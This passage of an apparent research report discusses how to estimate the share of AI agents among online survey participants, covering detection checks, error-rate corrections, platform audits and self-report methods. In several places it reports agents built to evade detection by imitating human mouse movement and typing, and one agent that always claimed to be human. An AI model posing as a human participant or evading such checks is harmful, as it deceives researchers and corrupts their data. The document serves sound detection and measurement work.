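Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with very few known negatives. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. In the validation study, the test gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

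Even in a very large survey, the corrected share can be uncertain because the check's false-positive rate is uncertain. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, used approximate figures from Spain's coronavirus antibody survey, in which about 5% of 61,075 people tested positive. The test had a sensitivity of 82.1%. Its validation found no false positives but was compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.5%. The corrected prevalence is 6.1% if the false-positive rate is zero, but 1.9% if it is 3.5%.

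When a check makes no errors in n independent validation trials, the upper 95% limit on its error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is f, the probability of no errors is (1 − f)ⁿ, which equals 5% when f ≈ 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody suffered a particular side effect. For Prolific's own agent check, which flagged none of the 125 people in Gordon's test, the limit is 3/125, or 2.4%.

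The same check caught all 125 agent runs, but they came from only five agents. Since runs of one agent tend to give similar results, the 125 catches may be little stronger evidence than five successes in five trials, which would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 55%.

Published validation samples can be much smaller. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a test in which participants identify a number in a video. All 27 students in one trial passed, so the false-positive rate could be as high as about 10%. In a larger trial, 181 of 182 managers on Prolific passed, which lowers that limit to about 3%. The one who failed might have been an agent, since the trial relied on Prolific's own screening for the managers' identities.

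Data from ordinary use can set a tighter limit on the false-positive rate, without a sample of participants known to be human. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used Prolific's check in two surveys, with about 1,800 participants in the US and 1,800 in the UK. The check flagged nobody in the US and two participants in the UK. The number of people wrongly flagged cannot exceed the total number flagged, so the false-positive rate in the US sample was probably below 3/1,800, or 0.17%, compared with the validation study's limit of 2.4%.

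The upper limit on the prevalence of agents in the US sample depends on what share of agents the check catches. If it catches every agent, prevalence was below 0.17%. If it catches one in five, the limit is 0.8%, and if the agents in use can all evade it, there is no limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports the same problem with an AI model that looked for errors in automated transactions. The model flagged nothing in one batch known to contain errors, and no correction could recover the true share. In the US survey, the check also returned no usable verdict on 2.8% of participants, about 50 people. They could all be human, but a few agents among them would affect the estimate more than anything else in the calculation.

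### Frequentist and Bayesian intervals

A frequentist 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The intervals above are the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, an approximation that works badly near zero. Flor and colleagues compared several methods on nearly a million simulated data sets. Four traditional intervals, three of which treat the error rates as exact, captured the true prevalence much less than 95% of the time. A newer frequentist method by Lang and Reiczigel and a Bayesian method both came close to 95%. But the simulated prevalences were spread evenly between zero and 100%, so few of the data sets resembled a panel in which 2% of participants are agents.

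A Bayesian analysis starts with probability distributions for the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, then gives more weight to combinations that predict the observed data well. The starting distribution for prevalence excludes negative values, so the estimated prevalence cannot be negative. If every value between zero and 100% is equally likely at the start for each quantity, the worked example with two validation samples of 100 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 8%. The lower end is below the frequentist interval's 1.3% because two false flags in 100 are also compatible with a false-positive rate of 5%, which would explain most of the 60 flags.

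The choice of method mattered in April 2020, when researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies. Fifty tested positive, or 1.5%. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers estimated prevalence at 2.5% to 4.2%, far above the number of known cases. But the test had produced two false positives among 401 known negatives, and if its true false-positive rate were three times as high, false positives alone would account for all 50 results. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the unadjusted counts and found an interval for prevalence of zero to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, reran the same model and got 0.1% to 1.8%. Using the same data, *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*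 (2020) found a second peak at zero in the distribution for prevalence, which simpler approximations can miss.

Estimates of agent prevalence often start from a flagged share of 1% or 2%, found by a check whose false-positive rate might be just as high.

Bayesian results also depend on how much researchers assume error rates vary between settings. Gelman and Carpenter tried a model in which each validation study of the antibody test had its own error rates. Only three studies had measured sensitivity, too few to rule out that the test had missed most infections in Santa Clara, so the interval for the infection rate extended up to 16%. When they assumed that sensitivity varied little between studies, the interval narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%. That assumption was reasonable for an antibody test but would be hard to defend for a check on AI agents, because the reCAPTCHA check in Rilla's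 survey caught every run by some agents and none by others.

A third approach, the bootstrap, repeats the whole calculation on randomly redrawn data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* redrew both its main data and its validation results 10,000 times. The method is easy to apply but fails when validation has found no errors, because every redraw will also contain none. For Gordon's 125 people, it would treat the false-positive rate as exactly zero.

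### From several checks to one probability

Researchers deciding whether to keep a particular participant need the probability that this person is an agent, as well as the overall share. In the worked example, 41 of the 60 flagged respondents are agents, so a flagged respondent has a 68% chance of being one, compared with 1.1% for an unflagged respondent.

Bayes' theorem extends this to several checks. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a participant is an agent divided by the probability that the participant is human. The starting odds come from the assumed prevalence. Failing a check multiplies the odds by s/f, and passing it multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). For the check in the example, failing multiplies the odds by 40 and passing multiplies them by 0.2. Suppose a second check catches 60% of agents and flags 5% of people. Failing it multiplies the odds by 12,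 and passing it multiplies them by 0.42. The table gives the probability that a participant is an agent for three assumed prevalences.

| Result | Assumed 1% | Assumed 5% | Assumed 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed both | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Failed the first only | 15% | 47% | 85% |
| Failed the second only | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| Passed both | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |

A participant who failed only the first check is probably human if agents are rare and probably an agent if agents are common, even though the participant's answers are the same in both cases.

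Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the checks err independently. This is doubtful for people, since someone who is tired or careless may fail several checks at once. If the two checks err independently, 0.1% of people fail both, but if everyone who fails the first check also fails the second, 2% fail both. Failing both would then multiply the odds by 24 instead of 480, and with an assumed prevalence of 5% the probability would be 56% instead of 96%. Validating each check separately cannot reveal this overlap, so researchers have to give both checks to the same known humans and count how many fail both.

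Even when participants are ranked by suspicion, the share of the top-ranked who are AI depends on prevalence. Wang and colleagues varied the share of AI responses in the samples they gave to their ASURRE text detector. Its ability to rank an AI response above a human one hardly changed. But when half of the respondents were AI, 67% of the ten most suspicious were AI. When 5% of the respondents were AI, only 29% of the top ten were, so a researcher who rejected all ten would reject about seven humans.

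### Conjointly's search for agents

In March 2026, Conjointly, a company that sells survey software and samples, used Bayes' theorem to look for AI agents among participants from its own panel suppliers (Gasior, 2026, *We went looking for survey bots. Here's what we found*). The company gave 200 US participants visual tasks from Affonso's set, leaving out one that both people and AI models found hard. Depending on the task, 78% to 96% of people normally succeed, while AI models fail between 51% and nearly 100% of the time. Gasior used each participant's results to calculate the probability that they were an agent, and counted anyone above 50% as a suspect. He repeated the calculation for five assumed prevalences of agents, from 5% to 25%.

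| | Assumed 5% | Assumed 15% | Assumed 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects out of 200 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Suspects who were speeding | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Suspects who were not speeding | 4 | 9 | 10 |

The number of suspects doubled although the answers stayed the same. For a participant to have a more than 50% probability of being an agent, their results must be more than 19 times as likely from an agent as from a person if the assumed prevalence is 5%, but only more than three times as likely if it is 25%. The five assumptions are therefore equivalent to five different thresholds on one score.

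Gasior concludes that 4% to 8% of the participants were suspects, and that the true prevalence was below the highest value assumed because the number of suspects levelled off. The conclusion about prevalence is sound, but the number of suspects is a simpler reason for it. If a quarter of the participants had been agents of the kind that fail these tasks, there should have been close to 50 suspects, but there were 16. The levelling off shows only that few participants scored between the thresholds.

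The suspects may all have been people. According to *Brief Commentary*, Affonso's traps flag 4.1% of people, so about eight flags could be expected from 200 people and no agents. The comparison is rough because Conjointly used a different rule for flagging, but it shows that false flags alone could explain the lowest count.

Gasior's other evidence also points mostly to people. Between 38% and 50% of the suspects sped through the survey, compared with about 7% of the others, and he argues that agents relying on images of the page tend to be slower than a hurried person. The suspects also used many different computers and phones, whereas a large operation would probably run its agents on similar machines. However, all eight suspects at the lowest assumption were women, compared with half of the other participants, which could mean that either people or agents were trying to fill a quota.

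After excluding the speeders, Gasior estimates that potential agents make up no more than 2% to 3%, and thinks the true figure is probably lower. The published counts support 2% only under the lowest assumption in the table. Under the other two, nine or ten suspects remain, or about 5%.

The result also applies only to participants who had passed Conjointly's usual quality controls. These controls removed another 109 respondents for inattention, extreme speeding, unfinished surveys and other reasons. Nobody tested whether any of the removed respondents were agents, so the prevalence before screening could have been considerably higher. Conjointly has a commercial interest in showing that its samples are sound, although it published enough detail for readers to question its figures.

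### Estimating the share instead of assuming it

Conjointly did not need to assume a prevalence, because the participants' results contain information about it. If a quarter of the participants are agents, their individual probabilities of being an agent should average about 25%, so an average of 10% would mean that an assumed prevalence of 25% was too high.

This suggests a procedure, which Saerens and colleagues developed for classifiers in general. It starts with any prevalence between zero and 100%, uses it to calculate each participant's probability of being an AI agent, and takes the average of those probabilities as the new prevalence. It repeats these steps until the prevalence stops changing. This is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains that it finds the prevalence that makes the whole set of observed results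 most likely.

In the worked example, an initial guess that 25% of respondents are agents gives each of the 60 flagged respondents a 93% probability of being an agent and each of the other 940 a 6.4% probability. The average is 11.6%. Using each average as the next guess gives 7.5%, then 6.1%, 5.6% and 5.3%. An initial guess of 1% rises to 1.9%, 3.0%, 3.9% and 4.5%. Both sequences converge to 5.1%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate. With a single yes-or-no check, the two methods always agree unless the Rogan-Gladen estimate is impossible. With 15 flags, for example, that estimate would be negative, while the averages would shrink towards zero. The repeated calculation is more useful with several checks or a continuous score, because it uses each participant's full result rather than only whether it passed a threshold.

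The procedure requires that agents and people in the survey each behave like those in the validation sample, so that only their proportions differ (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*). The probabilities must also be well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the participants given a 30% probability of being an agent really are agents. Ignoring the correlation between checks makes the probabilities poorly calibrated.

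The Conjointly calculation also allows for only two kinds of participant, ordinary people and agents. A careless person who fails most of the tasks resembles an agent more than an ordinary person, so the procedure would count that person as mostly agent. It can include a separate share for careless people, but that would require a validation sample of careless people to measure how they perform. Timing could help separate them from agents, if Gasior is right that careless people are faster.

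### Error rates that differ between groups

A single false-positive rate can also bias the estimate if the survey's mix of people differs from that of the validation sample. Suppose that a check wrongly flags 6% of people on phones and 1% of people on computers. In a validation sample with 20% phone users, its overall false-positive rate is 2%. In a survey where half of the people use phones, the rate is 3.5%, so 60 flags in 1,000 imply a prevalence of 3.3%, rather than the 5.1% implied by the 2% rate. Correcting each group with its own error rates and then combining the results avoids this problem. This requires enough known humans in every group, and few survey checks have been validated this way.

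Research on AI-generated text on the web has gone furthest in this direction. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 with two detectors. They used one Bayesian model to estimate prevalence and the detectors' error rates together. The model allowed false-positive rates to differ by language, type of website, length of text and how central a site was in the web's network of links. They estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The interval is narrow partly because they had so much data on false positives. Almost any flag on a page from before 2022 was a mistake, so the older pages served as a huge sample of known human writing.

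Survey platforms could do something similar if they kept records of typing and mouse movement from before 2025, when browsing agents became widely available. Those records would include some scripted bots, and people's devices and habits have changed since, but the records would still give each platform a false-positive rate for its own participants, based on thousands of people instead of a hundred. The estimate of sensitivity would still be less reliable. Visokay and colleagues took theirs from four collections of text of known origin, and no comparable collection exists for agents that take surveys for money.

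## What have audits of survey and crowdwork platforms found?

Two 2026 studies each used one set of checks across many platforms, and their figures differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI, depending on the platform.

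The first team, led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, registered its plan in advance and recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. The platforms included direct panels, marketplaces that draw on many suppliers, and hybrids of the two. The main check was Prolific's test for automated browser environments. According to Verasight (2026), a panel company that supplied one of the samples, the test checks for signs such as automated scripts, AI-driven browser tools and navigation patterns. The team also used six behavioural indicators, including mouse movement and a commercial fraud-risk score.

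Zhang's team first confirmed that their tests could distinguish three AI agents, run with various prompts, from people they had verified in person. They then gave the tests to participants on seven platforms. The Association for Psychological Science reports the results for three of those platforms.

| | Ten-platform audit (Gordon's team) | Seven-platform audit (Zhang's team) |
|---|---|---|
| Known agents | Five, with 25 runs each | Three, with various prompts |
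| Known humans | 124 Prolific members with high approval ratings | People verified in person |
| Known humans wrongly flagged | None | 2.4% |
| Flagged on MTurk | 11–16% | 40% |
| Flagged elsewhere | At most 1% | 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch |

### What a flagged share of 1% allows

Prolific's check made no errors in validation, but it was tested on so few people that its false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%. At that rate, a typical sample of 400 participants would produce about ten flags even if all of them were human. A platform with 1% of such a sample flagged would have only four flags, so it may have had no agents.

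Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the audit's check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses outside MTurk, or fewer than 48. A false-positive rate of 2.4% would have produced about 115 flags, so the check's average false-positive rate across these platforms is probably no more than about 1%. But a 1% rate would still be enough to explain every flag.

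The check's sensitivity is harder to estimate because the validation covered only five agents. Prolific's engineers built one of them to avoid detection, as a determined fraudster might. But Prolific also made the check, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check would detect a capable agent built by someone outside the company.

The table shows the prevalence implied by a flagged share of 1%. The 55% row is the lower limit from the previous section.

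| Sensitivity | No false positives | False-positive rate 0.5% | False-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 55% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% | 0% |

The audit is therefore good evidence that agents like the five in the validation were rare outside MTurk in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about agents that leave fewer traces in the browser. Chance also makes the results for any single platform somewhat uncertain, since four flags in 400 are compatible with a long-run flagged share of 0.3% to 2.5%.

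False positives cannot explain the MTurk result as easily. Even with a false-positive rate of 2.4%, the corrected share is 9% to 14%. A substantial share of the MTurk responses therefore came from software of some kind, unless the check wrongly flags people more often on MTurk than elsewhere. That could happen if many workers there use browser extensions that automate part of the job.

Gordon's team argues that this software was mostly scripted bots. The team gave three AI chatbots the same survey, and they outperformed people on nearly all measures of quality. The flagged responses did far worse than the chatbots; Gordon described them to Retraction Watch as "low consistency, low comprehension, low honesty". This is good evidence that the flagged responses did not come from well-made agents. But a cheap or badly instructed agent might also give poor answers, so the comparison doesn't show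 how much of the 9% to 14% was AI.

The chatbots' high scores also make it harder to interpret the audit's other main finding, that the quality of human data differs greatly between platforms. A capable agent that the check missed would count as an unusually attentive person and raise its platform's score. A high quality score is therefore not evidence that a platform is free of agents.

### If online workers fail more often than people in person

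If 2.4% of people on the platforms fail Zhang's tests, the same rate as in person, and the tests catch every agent, the correction formula gives an agent prevalence of 3.7% on Prolific, 7.8% on CloudResearch and 39% on MTurk. The table shows how these estimates change if people online fail more often.

| Share of people who fail | Prolific (6% failed) | CloudResearch (10% failed) | MTurk (40% failed) |
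|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 3.7% | 7.8% | 39% |
| 4% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 38% |
| 6% | 0% | 4.3% | 36% |
| 10% | Below zero | 0% | 33% |
| 20% | Below zero | Below zero | 25% |

The estimate for Prolific falls to zero if human participants there fail two and a half times as often as people tested in person. That is quite possible, since people probably pay more attention when a researcher is present. Affonso's visual traps flagged 4.1% of presumed humans on Prolific, and a similar rate would cut the estimate to about 2%. The psychologist Justin Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform. Carelessness on that scale could explain every failure on Prolific and CloudResearch.

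Carelessness could not account for the MTurk result, because people there would have to fail about 17 times as often as people tested in person. But MTurk has other problems. Litman's team found workers abroad there, who might fail a test because they knew too little English to understand it. AI-assisted humans may be an even larger group. *A Penny for Your Prompts* reports surveys from July and August 2025 in which Xu and Malkin suspected AI help in over 80% of responses in one MTurk sample, compared with under 10% on Prolific. They had admitted only workers with approval rates above 98%. They found no browser agents among their 250 participants on the two platforms.

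A person who pastes in a chatbot's answers may fail a test for AI without being an AI agent. The 40% failure rate is strong evidence that MTurk data are unreliable, but the number of AI agents among the participants who failed could be small.

### Why the audits disagree

The two teams used different checks, and that alone could produce a gap of this size. In Gordon's earlier comparison, the browser check flagged nobody, while the visual tasks flagged 29% of the same participants. Carelessness can make a person fail a test without making their browser look automated. An agent running in an ordinary browser may pass a browser check but fail a test of what it can see or do.

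Suppose that 60 of a platform's 1,000 respondents fail the tests and the browser check flags 10, matching the rates that the two audits found on their better platforms. At least three different populations would produce these results.

| | No agents | Few agents | More agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the sample | 0 | 10 | 37 |
| Agents who fail the tests | 0 | 10 | 37 |
| People who fail the tests | 60 | 50 | 23 |
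| Agents flagged by the browser check | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| People flagged by the browser check | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The two flagged shares could result from either of two cases. In the first, there are more agents, the browser check catches only 27% of them, and people fail the tests at the rate measured in person. In the second, there are few agents, the browser check catches all of them, and people fail the tests about twice as often as they did in person. Data on how the participants who failed the tests did on ordinary attention checks would help distinguish these cases, because most agents pass those checks.

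Platform choice explains less of the difference, because both teams sampled MTurk and still got results that differed by a factor of at least 2.5. Which participants they sampled within a platform may matter more. Retraction Watch notes that Gordon's study used participants with high approval ratings. If his team applied this filter to its platform samples as well as to the validation, it would have excluded new and low-rated accounts, where fraud is probably more common.

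Timing is a weaker explanation. If the spread of agents caused the gap, their share on the better platforms would have had to change about sixfold between two studies published in the same year. I know of no change that fast in the available records. Sehgal and colleagues, in a paper that appeared in October 2026, found no detectable increase in AI-assisted submissions on Prolific over more than three years. However, their data concern people who consulted ChatGPT, and agent use could have changed differently.

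Careless and fraudulent humans are a more convincing explanation. Gordon's team found that direct panels gave better human data than hybrids, and hybrids better data than marketplaces. These differences were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI assistance. *The Bot Olympics*, Paris's 2026 talk for CloudResearch, cites rates of problematic or fraudulent respondents of 18%, 22% and 32% on three commonly used platforms. A platform with many such people will have a high failure rate even if it has no agents. For the same reason, the fact that both audits found MTurk to be the worst platform is weak evidence about where agents are most common.

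A third study, *Mission Possible* by Celebi, Exley and colleagues, compared online participants with both AI agents and people in a laboratory. It also found high-quality data on some platforms and not others. The companion website from the Survey Data Quality Lab defines 13 checks and lets other researchers add their results. One check asks participants to type four numbers shown in a short video. Another requires that they typed their open answers by hand, and a third that no other response came from the same device. Separate results for each check can help to distinguish causes of bad data that a single overall failure rate would hide. If a platform's participants fail attention checks but type by hand, they are probably careless people, while shared devices suggest one person with several accounts.

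The most likely explanation for the gap is that many of the participants who failed in the seven-platform audit were people, and that the browser check missed some agents, though how many is unknown. The audits' conclusions are also closer than their numbers, since Zhang's team wrote that some platforms currently seem to provide data with a low rate of AI agents.

### The dispute over contamination

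After Westwood demonstrated his agent in 2025, researchers disagreed about whether agents were already contaminating real data. In early 2026 Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might have entered one of their own Prolific datasets. They pointed to the pattern of response times, including how each one related to the one before. Chetverikov replied that these signs could not prove bots were present, and the original team agreed in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*. The team maintained its warning, however, and recorded videos of bots, built through prompting alone, taking part in three typical behavioural experiments.

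In a letter presented as "empirical evidence that AI survey contamination is real and substantial", Westwood and Frederick reported the share of respondents they had flagged in their own survey. Rothschild and colleagues objected that the letter did not include the questionnaire, the sampling method or the analysis, so nobody could tell whether the share measured contamination or a flaw in the method. They also wrote that Westwood and Frederick gave no sign of having used established methods to discourage or remove AI-assisted answers. The flagged share was therefore probably higher than an ordinary researcher would see after routine quality control.

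Rothschild and colleagues describe the letter's figure as a rate of presumed AI assistance. If they are right, it does not measure how many agents were present, so even a high rate would not support the claim that autonomous agents have entered panels in large numbers. A high rate would still matter to anyone who needs people's own answers, and routine quality control may not remove all the AI-assisted ones.

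Gordon co-wrote that reply, and Westwood then objected to Gordon's own audit. Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had turned down an invitation to collaborate on the audit. He pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result, and that outsiders could not verify it because the company had not given them access to its check. Two of the audit's seven authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The other four are academics, who said that Prolific had not paid them.

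Gordon replied that the check had made no errors in validation and that the flagged responses looked nothing like those of real AI agents. He called the media attention to Westwood's study "a bit hyperbolic" but did not criticise the study itself. He has also argued in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that good platforms and well-designed surveys can keep the risk small. Natalia Pinzón of the University of California, Davis, who studies the integrity of survey data and had no part in the audit, called it "rigorous".

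Prolific has a lot to gain from the audit's conclusions. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Bradley, the chief executive, uses the audit to argue that direct panels such as Prolific are the best value. After applying a strict quality threshold, the team put the cost of a good respondent at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. But the audit also did not find many agents on Prolific's direct competitors, a result Prolific is unlikely to have arranged for its own advantage. Prolific has more of an interest in people believing that online samples in general are safe.

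The company also has a financial reason to avoid flagging submissions on its own platform. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises customers twice their money back for any AI agent that its checks miss. Under the detailed terms, however, Prolific pays only for submissions that its own check has flagged, and it pays in credit towards future studies. It therefore pays nothing for agents that the check misses, and would pay more if the check were more sensitive. There is no evidence that this has influenced the check, but it is a good reason for someone other than Prolific to measure the check's sensitivity.

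Westwood's objection about access is therefore serious. Prolific's customers can turn on the check in their own studies and see what it flags, but they cannot inspect how it works. The same objection applies to Westwood, who has withheld his agent's code. Rothschild and colleagues note that this prevents others from validating his central claims. Both sides have reasons for secrecy, since fraudsters could use a published agent or study a published check. As a result, outsiders cannot easily run Westwood's agent against Prolific's check, although that test would bear directly on the dispute.

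The two sides also disagree about whether AI agents can be detected. Litman told the Association for Psychological Science that CloudResearch can identify them with "pretty much 100% accuracy", because no agent yet moves and types like a person. Westwood said that detection is probably practically impossible except in narrow situations, and his agent imitates mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. The low flagged shares on good platforms are close to the true prevalence if Litman is right, but mainly reflect failing checks if Westwood is right.

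### CloudResearch's count

CloudResearch has published a much lower figure than either audit. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson reports that the company has detected fully autonomous AI agents trying to complete surveys on its platforms, and that they make up less than 0.1% of traffic. A few months earlier, he wrote that the company had found none. Most of the agents were crude and easy to catch, but a few were sophisticated and expensive to run.

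Robinson deliberately withholds the detection methods, but CloudResearch says elsewhere that it looks for "AI smells", such as text that appears on a page without any typing, or typing with an unnatural rhythm. Even if the method were known, supporting a figure as low as 0.1% would take a very large validation, because a check that wrongly flags one person in a thousand would produce that figure on a platform with no agents. To show that its false-positive rate is lower, the company would need to test about 3,000 known humans without a false flag. Robinson writes that the company is confident that the participants it counted are real agents, which suggests that staff looked beyond an automatic flag. If so, 0.1% is best read as a rough estimate of the share of participants CloudResearch recognised as agents, and the true share could be much higher.

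The figure is also hard to reconcile with the seven-platform audit, in which 10% of CloudResearch participants failed.

- If people on CloudResearch fail the tests as rarely as people in person, about 7.8% of its participants are agents, and the company recognises at most about one in 78 of them.
- If the company recognises nearly all agents, almost all the failures were people, and they failed about four times as often as people tested in person.

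The second possibility is easier to believe, because careless responding is common online. The two figures may also describe different populations. Robinson counts attempts across the company's platforms, possibly including agents that it turns away, while the audit tested participants already admitted to a survey. If screening works, agents should be even rarer among those participants than among all attempts, which makes the contrast with 10% greater.

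According to Paris, CloudResearch's prescreening system is used for more than 400 million surveys a year. Even if agents made only 0.1% of those attempts, they would account for more than 400,000 a year.

CloudResearch sells access to participants, which is easier if customers believe that agents are rare, and detection software, which is easier if they believe that agents are a growing threat. Robinson's message that the danger is real but the company has it under control suits both businesses. The figure could still be right, but nobody outside the company can check it.

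### Testing the checks blind

An independent test could measure how well a secret check detects agents without revealing how the check works. CloudResearch has announced such a test with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called the Bot Olympics, with $50,000 in prizes. Competitors will submit either agents or detection systems. Paris describes a first round with 500 real people and 500 runs of each agent. The judges at MIT will assign the identity codes, so the detectors' makers will not know which responses come from agents. The judges will then publish how many agents each system caught and how many people it wrongly flagged.

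This would answer much of Westwood's objection if Prolific and other companies take part. It would also test the checks against agents built by outsiders who want to win, which is closer to the real problem than testing them on in-house agents. A detector that flagged none of the 500 people would have a false-positive rate of at most 0.6%, about a quarter of the limit from Gordon's validation, so a flagged share of 1% would be much more informative.

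CloudResearch has a conflict of interest because it organises the contest and plans to enter its own detectors. According to the slides, the known humans will also come from Connect, its own panel. Its detectors may have an advantage with people whose behaviour the company has already recorded, and Connect's screening may exclude the careless people whom a check is most likely to mistake for agents. Recruiting some of the humans from a marketplace and verifying them by video would give a more realistic false-positive rate.

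Another planned study, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (AEA RCT Registry), would measure AI use across platforms in an experiment with about 4,000 participants. The researchers will combine keystrokes, mouse movement, pasting, AI-text detection and participants' own reports into prespecified indices. They will also vary base pay between study listings, which may show whether better pay reduces AI use. However, the indices mix signs of agents with signs of AI-assisted humans, so they would need validation on both groups before anyone could use them to count agents.

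## Can participants' own reports or records show how much AI they use?

People who use AI in a study usually know that they did, and the AI service usually keeps a record. Researchers can ask participants whether they used AI or request their chat histories, instead of inferring AI use from how they type or which tests they fail. Both methods mainly measure AI-assisted humans. They reveal less about AI agents, because an agent may deny being one and its operator can refuse to share records.

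Whether an agent admits to being AI depends on the product and its instructions. Operator always claimed to be human. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin tested three other agents 90 times each, and those that completed the survey usually reported using AI. Anthropic's Claude completed it 35 times and reported AI use in 34 of them, Perplexity's agent completed it 28 times and reported AI use in 27, and Google's Gemini always refused. None of the prompts told the agents to lie about this, but a fraudster's might.

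The operator's records would be better evidence, because a chat history could contain an instruction to complete a study, sent while the platform showed that study as in progress.

### Asking directly

Admitting to AI use often means admitting to breaking a rule. Prolific tells participants not to use AI tools unless the researcher asks them to (*Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?*). Xu and Malkin asked participants whether they had used AI and promised that the answer would not affect payment. None of their 150 Prolific participants admitted to it, although five had copied and pasted in ways that suggested they had used a chatbot. On MTurk, 39 of 49 participants had pasted in ways that suggested chatbot use, and 17 of those 39 admitted it.

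Some admissions may be false. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting for another 51 MTurk participants, 31% said they had used AI. But 29% of this sample gave irrelevant or yes-or-no answers to open questions, so some admissions may have been random clicks.

An explicit ban can make people less willing to admit AI use. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) had 720 Prolific workers summarise medical abstracts and then asked whether they had used ChatGPT. Thirty-one workers had finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted using it. Among workers given no instructions about AI, 15.8% admitted using ChatGPT, while a text classifier estimated that 27.6% had used it. Among those told not to use it, the figures were 3.0% and 24.0%. The evidence that the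 ban discouraged admissions is weak, because each group had only about 80 workers and the pattern did not recur when the researchers also blocked copying.

Different surveys can also get very different answers. In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, had reported 34% for open-ended questions alone. They promised participants that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies, according to Zulkey (2024) in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. Their participants could also say how often they used AI, which may be easier than answering yes or no. The two surveys reached different people at different times, so it is unclear which differences explain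 the gap.

Few workers volunteer that they used AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing. Forty-four had noticed AI use, but only nine of them had heard about it from a worker.

### The list experiment

A list experiment lets people report something sensitive without revealing their individual answers. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and show both the same list of harmless statements. One group's list also includes a sensitive statement, such as "I have used AI to help complete a study". Participants report only how many of the statements are true of them. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts should equal the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

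In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, and 14% of them have used AI.

| Number of true statements | Without the AI statement | With the AI statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 86 |
| 1 | 400 | 358 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 100 | 142 |
| 4 | – | 14 |
| Average | 1.50 | 1.64 |

The difference is 0.14, or 14%. Nobody can tell which of the 358 people who answered "one" have used AI. The 14 people who answered "four" have revealed that they have, so researchers try to include a harmless statement that is rarely true.

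This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. Only half of the participants see the sensitive statement, and the other statements add random variation. In the example, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 21%. If all 2,000 people answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be 0.8 points. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that a typical list experiment needs 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

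A double list experiment roughly halves the variance. Everyone answers two different lists, and the sensitive statement appears in one of them, chosen at random. Sehgal and colleagues used this design with 1,996 Prolific workers while asking the other 504 directly. The harmless statements were about Prolific, such as that the worker's most recent study had involved audio or video.

The list experiment estimated the share at 14.2%, with a 95% interval of 9.7% to 18.7%, compared with 11.3% for the direct question. The difference could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with workers having hidden nothing, but also with a true share about 8 points higher than workers admitted.

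Students seem to hide some of their AI use when asked directly. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, found almost three times as much AI cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates with a list experiment as with a direct question. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* describes another indirect method, which asks people about others in the same environment. About 60% admitted to using AI themselves, but they estimated that almost 90% of others did, though people may overestimate how much others use AI.

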